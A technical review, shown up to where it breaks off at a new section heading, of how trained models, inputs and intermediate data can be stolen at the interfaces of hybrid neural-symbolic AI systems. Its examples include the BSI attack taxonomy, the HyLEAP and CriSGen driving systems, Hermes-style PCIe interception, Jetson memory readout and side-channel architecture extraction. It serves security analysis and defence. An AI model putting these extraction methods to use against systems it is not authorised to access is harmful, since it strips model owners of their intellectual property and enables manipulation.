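# Theft of learned models and intermediate representations at the interfaces of hybrid AI systems

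## Hybrid systems, their interfaces and the three kinds of theft

A hybrid AI system combines a learned component, which is trained on examples and is usually a neural network, with a symbolic component, which works on explicit rules, facts or plans. Each component depends on data from the other, and these data cross an interface, meaning any channel or function that lets someone read or change a component's model, input or output. A person who listens in on that interface, or uses it without permission, may be able to steal the trained model, the data that go into it or the results that come out.

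In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) distinguish symbolic from learned AI by how the model is made. In symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, planners and constraint solvers, a developer writes the problem directly into a model that people can read. In learned AI, which they call connectionist, a training algorithm produces the model indirectly from data, and people usually cannot read the result. In *Security of AI-Systems*, a study the BSI commissioned from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and published, Müller, Vogt and colleagues (2022) examine how each class of symbolic and hybrid methods might be attacked. They call the learned component the "N-module" and the symbolic one the "S-module", but concede that the line between the two is blurred,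 since some researchers file Bayesian networks under probabilistic reasoning and others under machine learning.

### A network and a solver

*Sudoku Assistant*, by Guns, Gamba and colleagues, presents an everyday example of a hybrid system, a phone app that interprets a photographed sudoku and helps a player who is stuck. According to the developers' *Sudoku Assistant* page at KU Leuven, the software cuts the photograph into 81 cells and uses a pre-trained neural network to classify the digits. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules, can then complete the grid. The developers say the same techniques suit timetabling, scheduling and vehicle routing, where the rules may be a company's own.

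The amount of data the network passes to the solver makes a great difference. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, tested 3,000 puzzles with handwritten digits. In their baseline, the network passed on only its best guess for each filled cell. The guess was right 94.75% of the time, but a puzzle had 36.2 filled cells on average, and one wrong digit is enough to spoil it. The system solved only 14.67% of the puzzles, close to the 14% expected if the errors were independent (0.9475 to the power of 36.2).

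In the improved version, the network passes on nine probabilities per filled cell, one for each possible digit. The solver looks for the grid that obeys the rules and has the smallest sum of −log P over the filled cells, where P is the probability the network gave to the grid's digit in that cell. This is the same as maximizing the product of these probabilities, and it lets the solver replace the network's best guess for a cell when it breaks a rule. The share of solved puzzles rose to 92.33%, and to 92.93% once the solver also rejected readings that left more than one solution. When the network passed on only the likeliest digits for each cell, the system solved fewer puzzles, 86.33% with four digits and 55.43% with two.

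About 326 probabilities therefore cross the interface for an average puzzle. They are an intermediate representation, which is data that one component produces for another to use. Müller and colleagues call the symbolic kind an "intermediate abstraction". The engineer has a good reason to let rich data cross the interface, but an eavesdropper there would find the same rich data.

A developer doesn't have to write the rules by hand. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) describes a system that learned the sudoku rules together with digit recognition and solved 93.3% of its visual puzzles. Learning such rules also takes training effort, so a thief may want them as much as the network.

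### One-way flow and loops

In the sudoku system, data flow one way, from the network to the solver. Müller and colleagues call such a system sequential, and they use the same term when a symbolic component feeds a network. They call a system entangled if its components depend on each other in both directions. One of their examples is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which a tree search works through possible continuations and a network evaluates them for the search.

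A system can change type over its life. TAMER* is a planner that relies on a network's estimates of how promising each state is. During training, the planner also sends feedback to the network, but once the system is in use, data flow only from the network to the planner. An eavesdropper would therefore record different traffic during training than during use. Loops offer more to record, since data may go round many times before each output. The study looks most closely at two driving systems, HyLEAP, which steers a simulated car, and CriSGen, which generates critical traffic scenes for training one. Both are entangled.

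The order of the components also determines who can see the learned component's output. A sudoku player sees the finished grid but none of the probabilities. In the puzzles that Mulamba and colleagues solved correctly, about 5% of the filled cells held a digit that the network had not ranked first, but a player can't tell from the grid which digits were corrected. Judging by the grids, a player would think the digit recognition was more than 99% accurate, while someone reading the link would see that the network is right less than 95% of the time and how uncertain it is about each image. The learned output is also hidden in a 2016 system by Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, which Müller and colleagues include among their examples. Its network reduces a picture to the types and positions of objects, and a symbolic learner uses these to choose an action, which is all an onlooker sees.

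This holds for systems in which the network comes first. When a symbolic component guides a network, the network's output is usually the output of the whole system, so an ordinary user sees the same output as an eavesdropper would.

### The BSI scheme

The BSI study sorts attacks on hybrid systems into six patterns, in which an attacker either manipulates or steals the system's model, its input or its output. Each pattern applies to both components.

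| Attack pattern | Learned: input | Learned: model | Learned: output | Symbolic: input | Symbolic: model | Symbolic: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the model (MHM) | | X | | | X | |
| Manipulation of the input (MHI) | X | | | X | | |
| Manipulation of the output (MHO) | | | X | | | X |
| Theft of the model (THM) | | X | | | X | |
| Theft of the input (THI) | X | | | X | | |
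| Theft of the output (THO) | | | X | | | X |

Every pattern has one variant for sequential systems and one for entangled systems, which makes twelve in all.

Model theft means obtaining a component's parameters, structure or knowledge base, or a working copy of the component. In a learned component, the model comprises the network's architecture and weights, its hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses) and auxiliary data. In a symbolic component, it may be an ontology, a planning model or a library of past cases. Such a library can consist largely of personal data. Müller and colleagues mention a bank system that assesses loan risks by comparing them with earlier cases. Anyone who stole its library would get the personal data directly, without having to reconstruct it.

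Input theft means obtaining the data that go into a component, directly or by reconstruction, and output theft means obtaining what a component or the whole system produces. In the sudoku app, these would be the photograph and the finished grid. The probabilities passed from the network to the solver fit both definitions, and the study's wording leaves their classification unclear. It defines a hybrid system's input and output as the external ones, but it also gives the interface access to both components' inputs and outputs. If thefts are classified by component, as in the table, stealing the probabilities is both output theft against the network and input theft against the solver.

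The distinction between theft and manipulation follows an older one in IT security, between confidentiality and integrity. Theft violates confidentiality, which Berghoff and colleagues define as the protection of data against unauthorised access. Manipulation violates integrity, which they define as the guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. A thief only needs to read the data, and the system keeps working as before, so the operator has less to notice.

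In practice, theft may lead to manipulation. Müller and colleagues name two aims of theft, taking intellectual property and preparing a manipulation. In an adversarial attack, for example, someone crafts an input so that the system produces a wrong output. Müller and colleagues write that to design such an attack with complete knowledge of a sequential system, the attacker would first have to steal both models and the recorded inputs and outputs of both components. They also argue that hybrid systems are harder to manipulate in a targeted way than a network alone, because the attacker must understand how the components interact. That argument does not apply very well to theft, because anyone with access can copy a file or record a message without understanding it, and study it afterwards.

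### How much the interface exposes

For this scheme, Müller and colleagues assume that every hybrid system has an interface through which a user can retrieve and update the inputs, outputs and models of both components. The one exception is that nobody can alter or exchange the trained network while the system is in use, though a user can still read it.

This is a strong assumption. If the interface returns the network's parameters on request, anyone with access to it can steal the model. Commercial services rarely allow this, and the study itself notes that Google's Cloud Vision strictly restricts access to model architecture, parameters and training data. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, survey attacks on "compound" AI systems, which combine several models with ordinary software. They rank attackers by access: remote use of the software, administrator rights over it, the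 ability to read out hardware measurements, and physical possession of the machine. On that scale, the BSI assumption gives a remote user roughly the access of an administrator.

The assumption is easier to defend for symbolic components and during training. Developers have to inspect and replace models while they train them. Müller and colleagues also describe online planners, which revise a plan while it runs. These planners have a programming interface that lets a caller read the entire internal planning model during planning. The assumption establishes very little about a finished network behind a commercial service, so one has to examine what real interfaces and traffic disclose.

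### Three routes to the same loot

Interception means reading data as they pass between two other parties. The eavesdropper needs no account but gets only what is sent while they are listening. For instance, an online planner receives feedback from the controller that carries out its plan, and Müller and colleagues point out that someone could intercept this feedback without any access to the planner or its model.

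Unauthorised use means calling the system's interface, or opening an external store of models, without permission. The thief then gets whatever the interface or store returns, possibly the complete model at once.

In query-based extraction, the thief is a permitted user who sends ordinary requests, records the answers and trains a surrogate model to imitate them. The surrogate usually behaves like the original but has different parameters.

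Banerjee and colleagues draw the main distinction differently. They call an attack algorithmic if it relies only on a model's inputs and outputs, wherever the model runs, and they give model extraction as an example. Attacks through software or hardware are system attacks. These include interception, unauthorised use and side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something about its data.

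Ordinary incidents do not always fit into one of these categories. A weight file, for example, holds a network's trained parameters. An intruder who downloads it from the company's model store has made unauthorised use of the store, while one who records it as a developer uploads it to the running system has intercepted it. Both acts are model theft and yield the same file. An engineer who is allowed to open the file and takes a copy to a new employer is harder to classify. The company had granted the engineer access, but not for this purpose, and no identity check at the interface would have stopped the copy.

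If a sudoku app writes the network's probabilities to a log and a stranger reads it a week later, this is unauthorised use of a store, because nothing was in transit. The stranger still learns exactly what a wiretap would have yielded. Interception and unauthorised use of a store are even harder to distinguish in CriSGen, whose parts exchange some of their intermediate results as files, so that anyone with read access to the shared file system can follow the traffic. Stealing a single logged message is input or output theft, but a long log that also contains the images can be used to train a surrogate, which is model theft.

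A customer with a paid account may be able to collect enough answers to build a copy of the model without breaking into any system. This is not output theft, because the provider has sold every answer. Müller and colleagues classify it as model theft, in one sentence on repeated legitimate requests. They set no threshold for how many requests are too many, and it is hard to see where one would lie, since any single request in a long series can look like normal use. Whether the customer is a thief or a heavy user depends on what happens to the answers afterwards and whether the contract allows it. The same is true of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

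### Limits of the BSI study

Müller and colleagues found the security of hybrid AI largely unexplored and reasoned by analogy with research on AI safety. They call their results hypotheses, most of which still need empirical support, and describe the example attacks in their chapter on symbolic methods as "mostly hypothetical". They report no experiments on hybrid systems and recommend that researchers build a test system. They also know of no hybrid system with an interface secured in the way they advise.

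The study gives theft the least attention. Its entry on manipulating HyLEAP's model fills about a page and covers methods, motives, required skills and countermeasures. The entry on stealing HyLEAP's model, input or output has only two sentences, as does the theft entry for CriSGen. The study has separate theft entries for systems that convert a knowledge graph into training data for a network, but the one labelled output theft describes an attacker who alters the output stream and sends the receiver different results. This is manipulation under the study's own scheme, so readers have to get the meaning of output theft from the table of patterns. For hybrid methods in which a symbolic component explains or checks a network, the study discusses only manipulation.

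The study's brief may partly explain this. According to DFKI, it was meant to analyse how far hybrid methods might have better security properties than purely non-symbolic ones. That question leads naturally to robustness against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs, and keeping a model confidential does not make it more robust to either.

The study's fullest account of theft concerns planners that have no learned component. The thief reads the description of the planning problem and the finished plans, either from a data store or from the line between the planner and the controller. This material may help a competitor improve its own planning model, or it may be resold or used for extortion. The thief may even infer the victim's goals from a series of past plans. The account should apply equally to hybrid systems whose symbolic half is a planner, since the theft doesn't depend on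 the absence of a learned component. However, the study presents it only as a scenario and gives no case in which anyone carried it out.

### A wider meaning of "hybrid"

The term "hybrid system" has since widened. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) use both "hybrid system" and "AI agent" for foundation models, such as large language models, that interact with non-machine-learning software. One of their examples connects a code-writing model to a Python interpreter, a web server and a database. Most defences they found protect only the model, and only a few early ones address the whole system. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) stays closer to the older pattern, with a neural planner that feeds structured input to an independent symbolic component in business software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical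 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that in physical systems built on foundation models, a failure at any boundary can invalidate guarantees established elsewhere.

The six patterns fit these newer systems with little adjustment, since each part still has a model, an input and an output, but the traffic is different. When a language model calls a database, the intermediate representation is mostly text, code and records, which an eavesdropper can read without knowing anything about the network that produced them.

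## What an eavesdropper could learn from two driving systems

HyLEAP and CriSGen, the two driving systems that the BSI study examines most closely, both come from DFKI. Their developers have published enough detail to trace what passes between the components and work out what an eavesdropper could learn.

### One time step in HyLEAP

HyLEAP must drive a simulated car to its goal quickly without hitting pedestrians. The car can detect the exact position of every pedestrian within 50 metres unless an obstacle blocks its view, but it cannot detect where they are going. Researchers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A program that solves a POMDP works with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world.

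As Pusse and Klusch explain in *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars* (2019), the symbolic component is IS-DESPOT, a planner for POMDPs, and the learned component is a network that estimates how promising a situation is. One time step goes like this:

1. The simulator sends the planner an observation, with the car's position, speed and orientation and the positions of the visible pedestrians. The planner also receives a cost map, a grid on which roads are cheap and sidewalks and obstacles expensive.
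2. A path planner computes a drivable route on this map, and the route gives the steering angle.
3. IS-DESPOT has to decide whether the car accelerates, brakes or holds its speed. It builds a belief tree, with the current belief at the root and simulated actions and observations as branches.
4. For each new node in the tree, the planner sends the network a description of the simulated state. The network returns an estimate of the reward the car can still collect from there. The planner takes this estimate as an upper bound on the node's value and computes a lower bound itself, from the number of steps until a collision.
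5. The planner carries the bounds back to the root and extends the tree until the two bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out. It picks the action with the highest lower bound, the simulator executes it, and the planner destroys the tree.

The state description is mainly a colour picture, 84 by 84 pixels, of the cost map around the car, with the car's past and planned paths drawn in. The description also includes the car's speed and last action. The network keeps a memory of earlier steps, so its estimate depends on more than the latest picture.

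| Link | What crosses it | Kind of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator to planner | Car state, pedestrian positions, cost map | Input theft |
| Planner to network | Picture of each simulated state, speed, last action | Output theft against the planner, input theft against the network |
| Network to planner | Estimated value, probabilities for the three accelerations | Output theft against the network, input theft against the planner |
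| Planner to car | Steering angle and acceleration | Output theft |
| Simulator to network, in training | Rewards | Input theft |
| Planner to network, in training | The planner's own action probabilities | Output theft against the planner, input theft against the network |
| Developer or model store to system | Network weights, settings, planning model | Model theft |

The two published accounts differ on one of the network's inputs, the reward. Müller and colleagues write that the network stops receiving rewards once training ends, while Pusse and Klusch list the last reward among its inputs without distinguishing training from later use.

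The table also does not show that Müller and colleagues count the current belief tree as part of the planner's model. The planner destroys each tree within a fraction of a second, but someone who records the link keeps a description of every node sent to the network. A long enough recording therefore contains pieces of the planner's model as well as its output.

### What the recorded values mean

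Anyone at the roadside could see most of what crosses the outer links, such as where the pedestrians stood and whether the car braked. The values the network returns are visible only on the inner link, and they are fairly easy to interpret because Pusse and Klusch published the reward scheme. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, hitting a pedestrian loses 1,000, and each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.98. Without the smaller penalties, a goal 50 steps away is worth about 364 points now (1,000 × 0.98^50), and a collision five steps away is worth about −904 (−1,000 × 0.98^5). A listener who saw a value near −900 could infer that the network predicts a collision within a few steps.

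Most of the states sent over this link are simulated and never occur. IS-DESPOT deliberately simulates unlikely outcomes such as crashes, because ordinary sampling tends to miss them. The eavesdropper therefore records the network's estimates for dangerous situations that the car may never get into. Someone who only watched the car would have to wait a long time to see how it behaves in them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network estimates the value of 200 states per step and the car takes ten steps a second. An eavesdropper would record 2,000 pairs of state and value every second, or 7.2 million an hour. Someone who saw only the final actions would record 36,000 of them in the same hour.

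Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, ran HyLEAP to compare it with their own successor system and measured an average of 39.54 nodes per belief tree and about 226 milliseconds per step. If each node causes one request to the network, an eavesdropper could record about 175 pairs a second, or 630,000 an hour, against some 16,000 actions. The figure in the invented example is therefore about eleven times too high, but the measured rate still gives forty recorded values for every action. The pictures would fill about 13 gigabytes an hour at one byte per colour value, which is easy to store.

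The count still overstates what a thief would gain. All the nodes in one tree come from the same traffic scene, so many of the pictures differ only slightly, and the 630,000 pairs contain far less information than pairs from 630,000 unrelated scenes would.

Pusse and Klusch put HyLEAP's source code and test scenes online, so nobody needs to steal it. Here it stands in for a proprietary system of the same design, whose owner would want to keep the network private. Training HyLEAP took seven days, which gives a rough idea of the computing time a thief would save by stealing the trained network.

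### Later versions

When Müller and colleagues wrote, HyLEAP had run only in the driving simulator OpenDS. Its developers' group has since presented two related systems, which it tested in another simulator, CARLA. An eavesdropper would find different data traffic in each of the two.

*HyLEAR* (Gupta and Klusch, 2023) reversed the roles of the components. It uses IS-DESPOT only during training, when the network learns from the planner's actions. Afterwards the network chooses the car's speed by itself, so there is no longer a stream of simulated states. This also makes the system faster. In the same tests, HyLEAR took 71.5 milliseconds per step and HyLEAP took 215.8, with similar crash rates (19.88% and 19.26%).

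This leaves an eavesdropper less to intercept, but it makes the network more useful to a thief because the network has learned some of the planner's skill. A copy of HyLEAP's network would estimate the value of situations and still need a planner, whereas a copy of HyLEAR's network could control a car's speed once a path planner supplied the route.

HyPlan also exchanges values, but adds a confidence measure to each. The planner stops searching early where confidence is high, so Pfaffmann and colleagues counted only 15.62 nodes per tree. By the same arithmetic as before, a listener would record about 97 values a second, fewer than with HyLEAP. The confidence measure would also show in which situations the network is least confident, which is useful to anyone planning to manipulate the system.

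The exposure of the inner link depends on the installation. *Carla-CTS02*, by dikshant2210, instructs users of the CARLA version of HyLEAP to set a port number for communicating with the planner, so the planner evidently runs as a separate program. If both programs run on one computer, the messages need not leave it, and a listener would first have to get into that computer. If a company moved the network to a server, the same messages would travel over a cable or a radio link.

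### CriSGen and its files

*CriSGen* (Nonnengart, Klusch and Müller, 2019) starts from a traffic scene that a car has handled well and looks for similar scenes in which the car would hit a pedestrian if it drove the same way. In a small example, a pedestrian walks from (0, 0) to (0, 1) at one metre per second and then crosses the street to (10, 1). The car starts at (3, 70) and drives down the street at ten metres per second. It reaches the crossing point after the pedestrian has left its path, so they don't collide.

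CriSGen now replaces the height at which the pedestrian crosses with an unknown, c. It translates the pedestrian's path and the car's manoeuvre into a hybrid automaton, a formal model of continuous motion that switches between phases. (The word "hybrid" has nothing to do with hybrid AI here.) An external algebra program, REDUCE, eliminates time and position from the resulting formulas and leaves a condition on c alone:

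27 ≤ 11c ≤ 53 or −53 ≤ 9c ≤ −27

The first half is easy to check by hand. The pedestrian reaches the crossing point after c seconds and is within a metre of the car's line between two and four seconds later. The car is at height 70 − 10(c + s) when the pedestrian has been crossing for s seconds. It hits the pedestrian if this height is within three metres of c, that is, if 70 − 10s − 11c lies between −3 and 3. Letting s run from 2 to 4 gives 27 ≤ 11c ≤ 53, so the dangerous crossing points lie between about 2.5 and 4.8 metres. The second half covers a pedestrian who first walks away from the car. CriSGen picks values close to the original scene, such as 2.5 and −3.5, and turns them into new training scenes.

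The programs that share this work exchange data through the shared file system and through remote procedure calls, in which one program has another run a function and return the result. The study does not specify which results take which route. The shared file system may still hold files from earlier runs. An eavesdropper on the remote calls gets only those made while listening, but sees each request with its answer. If REDUCE was called remotely, the eavesdropper would see the long formula go in and the short condition come out.

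The intermediate results differ in how much they reveal:

- The original scene shows what the developers train the car on.
- The manoeuvre shows how the car drove. It is the output of the learned component, and in the published set-up that component is HyLEAP, so a thief would get HyLEAP's driving without going near HyLEAP.
- The abstracted scene, with its unknowns, shows which features the developers think worth varying.
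- The condition on the unknowns describes every variant in which the manoeuvre fails. It belongs to the symbolic component's model, so copying it is model theft.
- The new scenes are the symbolic component's output and the car's next lessons. A program called the Scenario Manager stores them together with many initial scenes, and Müller and colleagues think it would take great effort to detect someone intercepting what it sends.

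The condition is the most revealing item for its size. Nonnengart and colleagues guarantee that it misses no critical variant within the chosen unknowns, so one line of algebra replaces a long series of simulated crashes. But it assumes that the car repeats the recorded manoeuvre exactly, whereas a car that saw the pedestrian take a different path might brake. The new scenes are also used to train the car out of the weakness, so an old condition may describe mistakes that the finished car no longer makes. A thief with the conditions from a whole training run would still have a good list of things to test on the finished car, and a competitor would have a set of ready-made training scenes.

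Müller and colleagues suggest merging the symbolic programs into one, which would remove most of these links.

### Whether complexity protects a hybrid system

Müller and colleagues call hybrid systems harder to manipulate, and they suggest that for HyLEAP the "comparatively immense in-depth knowledge and skills" an attacker needs might count as a built-in mitigation. Their reasoning assumes that the attacker wants a particular effect on the system's behaviour, that achieving it requires understanding both components and how their data depend on each other, and that this understanding is harder to acquire for a hybrid system than for a network alone. If all three assumptions hold, fewer attackers will succeed.

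HyLEAP's design may limit the harm from manipulation. Suppose an attacker reverses the rewards during training, so that the network learns to assign high values to crashes. This corrupts the upper bounds in the belief tree, but the planner still computes the lower bounds itself and uses them to choose its action. Müller and colleagues therefore expect the car to drive no worse than with the planner alone. To do more harm, the attacker would have to know about the lower bounds and change them too.

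The study also contains counterexamples. An attacker who deletes pedestrians from the planner's observations needs to know only where the observations enter. Müller and colleagues consider it easy to replace the condition on c in CriSGen with one that is well-formed but useless. They exempt "brute force" sabotage from the argument. The third premise is doubtful wherever the design is public, as HyLEAP's is, and they concede that attackers can sometimes guess the design when a field relies on a few standard models. Complexity therefore hinders subtle manipulation much more than crude damage.

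The argument's first premise is false for theft, because a thief does not need to change the system's behaviour. According to the study, an attacker needs "at least read access" to steal CriSGen's models, inputs or outputs, but needs write access and detailed knowledge of the parameters and abstraction rules to manipulate its input.

A hybrid system's complexity may even help a thief. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid systems have a broader attack surface because they have more components and connections. A network that drives the car alone evaluates one situation per step and has no planner to exchange data with. At the measured rate, HyLEAP evaluates about forty situations per step, and each evaluation crosses a link.

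A defender of the argument could answer that unlabelled data are hard to use, so complexity would still deter thieves who steal only what they can use. Suppose an eavesdropper recorded a proprietary system built like HyLEAP but had no documentation. Each message to the network would be a string of 21,168 colour values and a few other numbers, and each reply would be four numbers. Nothing in the recording would label the string as a map or one of the four numbers as an expected reward. The same picture could receive different values at different times, because the network's output also depends on earlier steps. Even a perfect copy of the network would be useless without a planner that produces states in the same format. In their entry on theft from planners, Müller and colleagues list understanding the models' syntax and semantics among the skills required.

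This reply is good about the working copy, since a network that assigns values to states cannot drive a car by itself. It is less convincing about the data. The number 21,168 is 84 × 84 × 3, and anyone who guesses this and displays the string as a picture will see a street with a route drawn on it. The thief can also train a surrogate on the values without knowing what they mean, because each value already labels its state.

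The reply is weakest for symbolic data. Planning models are usually written in PDDL, a standard language, and CriSGen's scenes are XML files in the simulator's format. Anyone who knows school algebra can understand 27 ≤ 11c ≤ 53 once the scene file shows what c stands for. Müller and colleagues consider the symbolic half of a hybrid system easier to explain than the network, and a thief can understand it more easily for the same reason.

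An obscure format delays the thief, who still has time to find a leaked manual or hire someone who knows the system. The delay protects data that soon lose their value, such as a pedestrian's position at a given moment, but it does little to protect a library of training scenes, which may stay useful for years.

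## Model theft: copying a learned model in transit or rebuilding it from leaks

A trained network must be moved before anyone can use it. The developer sends it to the customer as a download or inside a finished device. Whenever the device starts, it copies the weights from storage into main memory. Many devices then send the weights to an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. A separate GPU usually connects to the main processor through PCIe, the standard connection for cards that plug into a computer's main board.

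In a car built like HyLEAP, the planner might run on the main processor and the network on a GPU. The link between the two chips would then carry the network's weights at start-up, and afterwards the planner's pictures and the network's values.

Loading the weights takes very little time. A model with 7 billion 16-bit (2-byte) weights fills 14 gigabytes and crosses a link of 32 gigabytes per second in 0.44 seconds. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, the link between processor and GPU runs at 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and would move the same model in about eight milliseconds. An eavesdropper must record at the link's speed and be listening when the model loads. Someone who owns the device can make the model load by restarting the device.

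Developers can encrypt the download and the disk, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that without special protection, the weights are readable in main memory and on the links between chips. Anyone with enough privileges or physical access can copy them there.

### The Hermes attack

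*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest case of interception. A company sells its model inside a device, for a licence fee that may reach a million dollars a year, and a thief working for the customer wants to avoid the fee. Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer has protected everything except the link between the main processor and the GPU. The disk is encrypted, the device starts only approved software, and the processor keeps the model in a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program's memory from the machine's operator. The thief can still open the case and insert a protocol analyser, a commercial instrument for testing such links, into that link.

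The traffic is harder to interpret than to record. Nvidia does not publish the format of the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. The traffic also does not include the type of each layer, because the main processor has already handled that information. Processing a single image generates millions of packets, many out of order, and only 1 to 2% of all packets matter for the reconstruction.

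Zhu and colleagues did most of the work in an offline phase, using networks whose structure they knew. They worked out the relevant command formats and found that each type of layer starts characteristic GPU programs. So they built a database that links these programs to layer types and records where each command holds the layer's settings. In the online phase, the analyser recorded the link while the victim's device classified one image. Their software then sorted the packets, discarded the irrelevant ones and used the database to assemble the network with its weights.

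They tested this on three Nvidia consumer GPUs (GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti). One of the three victim networks, the MNIST model, reads handwritten digits, and the other two recognise objects in small photographs.

| Network | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copies from all three GPUs | Time to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
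| ResNet | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

Each test used 10,000 images, so one more correct answer would have changed the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. All nine copies therefore got as many images right as their originals. There is little reason to expect their answers to individual images to differ, since the weights were taken directly from the link rather than estimated, but equal totals don't prove that every answer matched.

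The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, which switch off random parts of a network during training and do nothing afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also report recovering the hyper-parameters, which they define as training settings such as the learning rate, but the values they list, such as filter sizes and strides, are part of the architecture. A finished network does not use its learning rate, so the rate would not appear on the link. A thief could use the copy immediately but would have to find new settings to train it further.

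The method's main limit was model size. The analyser could store four gigabytes in each direction, and Zhu and colleagues found that a 500-megabyte network slightly exceeded this because GPU commands and packet headers add so much data. If the traffic grew in proportion, the 14-gigabyte model would produce more than 110 gigabytes, too much even for the 64-gigabyte analyser they mention as an upgrade. They suggest recording a large model in several pieces but did not try it. The times in the table exclude the offline phase, and a thief would have to repeat part of it for each new type of GPU, since the positions of the settings differed even among these three.

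The attack does not depend on how the network's output is used, so it should work on the learned component of a hybrid system. HyLEAP's network has a memory of earlier steps, and Zhu and colleagues did not test layers with such memory, so the database would need new entries. The attack should not recover the symbolic component, because a planner or solver normally runs on the main processor and its rules never cross the link to the GPU.

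### GPU links since 2020

Zhu and colleagues named encrypting the link as a possible defence, but ordinary GPUs could not do it at the time. Nvidia has since added it to its data-centre products. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company introduced "confidential computing", a protected mode of operation, with its Hopper generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100, a Hopper GPU, encrypts data crossing PCIe but not data sent directly between H100s. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

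The protection slows the system somewhat. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for encrypted copies to a Blackwell GPU, so the 14-gigabyte model would take 1.4 seconds to load. Once the model was running, a well-configured server lost only 1 to 3% of its throughput.

An eavesdropper on such a link would record ciphertext. But the operator has to switch the mode on, and the main processor has to support it. The only GPUs on NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one kind of confidential software, are the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000. The list omits GeForce cards, which Zhu and colleagues attacked, and Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras. A developer who sells a model inside a camera or a car is therefore less likely to have this protection than one who rents a server. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence for models on servers, still lists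 Hermes-style snooping as a threat.

On a Jetson module, the processor and the accelerator share one memory, so there is no PCIe link between them to tap, but theft is easier. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) loaded two image classifiers and a small language model on a Jetson AGX Xavier and read their weights out of the shared memory. All three copies matched the originals byte for byte. The attack required administrator rights, which a device's owner often has, but no software flaw.

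Naskar's attack is unauthorised use, while Hermes is interception. Hermes also makes it more plausible that a user can read the trained network on devices of this kind, as the BSI study assumes.

### What memory addresses reveal

Encrypting the data on a bus does not necessarily hide the addresses, which tell the memory what to deliver. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much of a network someone could reconstruct without seeing any data in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. Their attacker has one device and listens passively to its PCIe link and its GPU's memory bus. The attacker can see when each GPU program starts and ends, and the time, address and type (read or write) of each memory access.

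These records show how long each program ran and how much it read and wrote, which hints at the kind of layer it computed. A ReLU layer, for example, replaces negative values with zero and writes as many values as it reads, whereas a pooling layer summarises neighbouring values and writes fewer. If a program reads from addresses that an earlier program wrote to, the attacker can infer that the two layers are connected.

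The hints are often ambiguous, and Hu and colleagues got about 30% of the programs wrong when they identified each one separately. They therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, which uses the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear word. This works because network designs are repetitive. For instance, a convolution layer often comes before a normalisation layer and a ReLU layer. The researchers generated 8,500 random networks, trained a recogniser on 80% of them and tested it on well-known designs.

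They scored the predicted layer sequence by its label error rate, which is the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, divided by the true number of layers. The rate was 0.017 for VGG19, 0.040 for ResNet34 (about four corrections per hundred layers) and 0.132 for the much more complicated NASNet.

The attacker also has to find the dimensions of each layer. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, give the relation for a convolution layer:

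X′ = (X − R + 2P)/S + 1

Here X and X′ are the widths of the input and output, R is the width of the filter, P is the padding added at each edge, and S is the step by which the filter moves. Suppose the attacker knows that a layer's input and output are both 28 wide and that the step is 1. A filter of width 3 with a padding of 1 fits, since 28 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 28, but so does a filter of width 5 with a padding of 2, since 28 − 5 + 4 + 1 = 28. The attacker needs further measurements, such as how many weights the chip reads, to decide between them.

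Such ambiguities add up over many layers, and an earlier attack had left 24 possible structures for the network AlexNet. Weerasena and Mishra narrowed the choice by also using how an accelerator reuses data between steps. They recovered the structures of AlexNet and three other networks on generic versions of two common accelerator designs.

An extracted architecture contains no weights, so the thief still has to train the network, but it can help an attacker manipulate the original model's output. Hu and colleagues altered images so that a ResNet18 would assign them to a wrong class of the attacker's choice. They designed the alterations on substitute models and then tested them on the ResNet18. The attempts succeeded 75.9% of the time when the substitutes had the extracted architecture, 43% when they had other ResNet designs, and at most 25.5% when they had unrelated designs. Knowing only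 the network's family therefore helped considerably, and many developers disclose the family themselves.

Hu and colleagues used Nvidia's profiling software on a K40 GPU to produce the measurements that a bus tap would have supplied. A real tap might give poorer data. To test this, they added random errors of up to 30% to the recorded data volumes, which doubled the label error rate on their random networks from 0.08 to 0.16. That loss is modest, but errors in data volume are only one of the things that could go wrong with a real probe.

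### Weights from power and radiation

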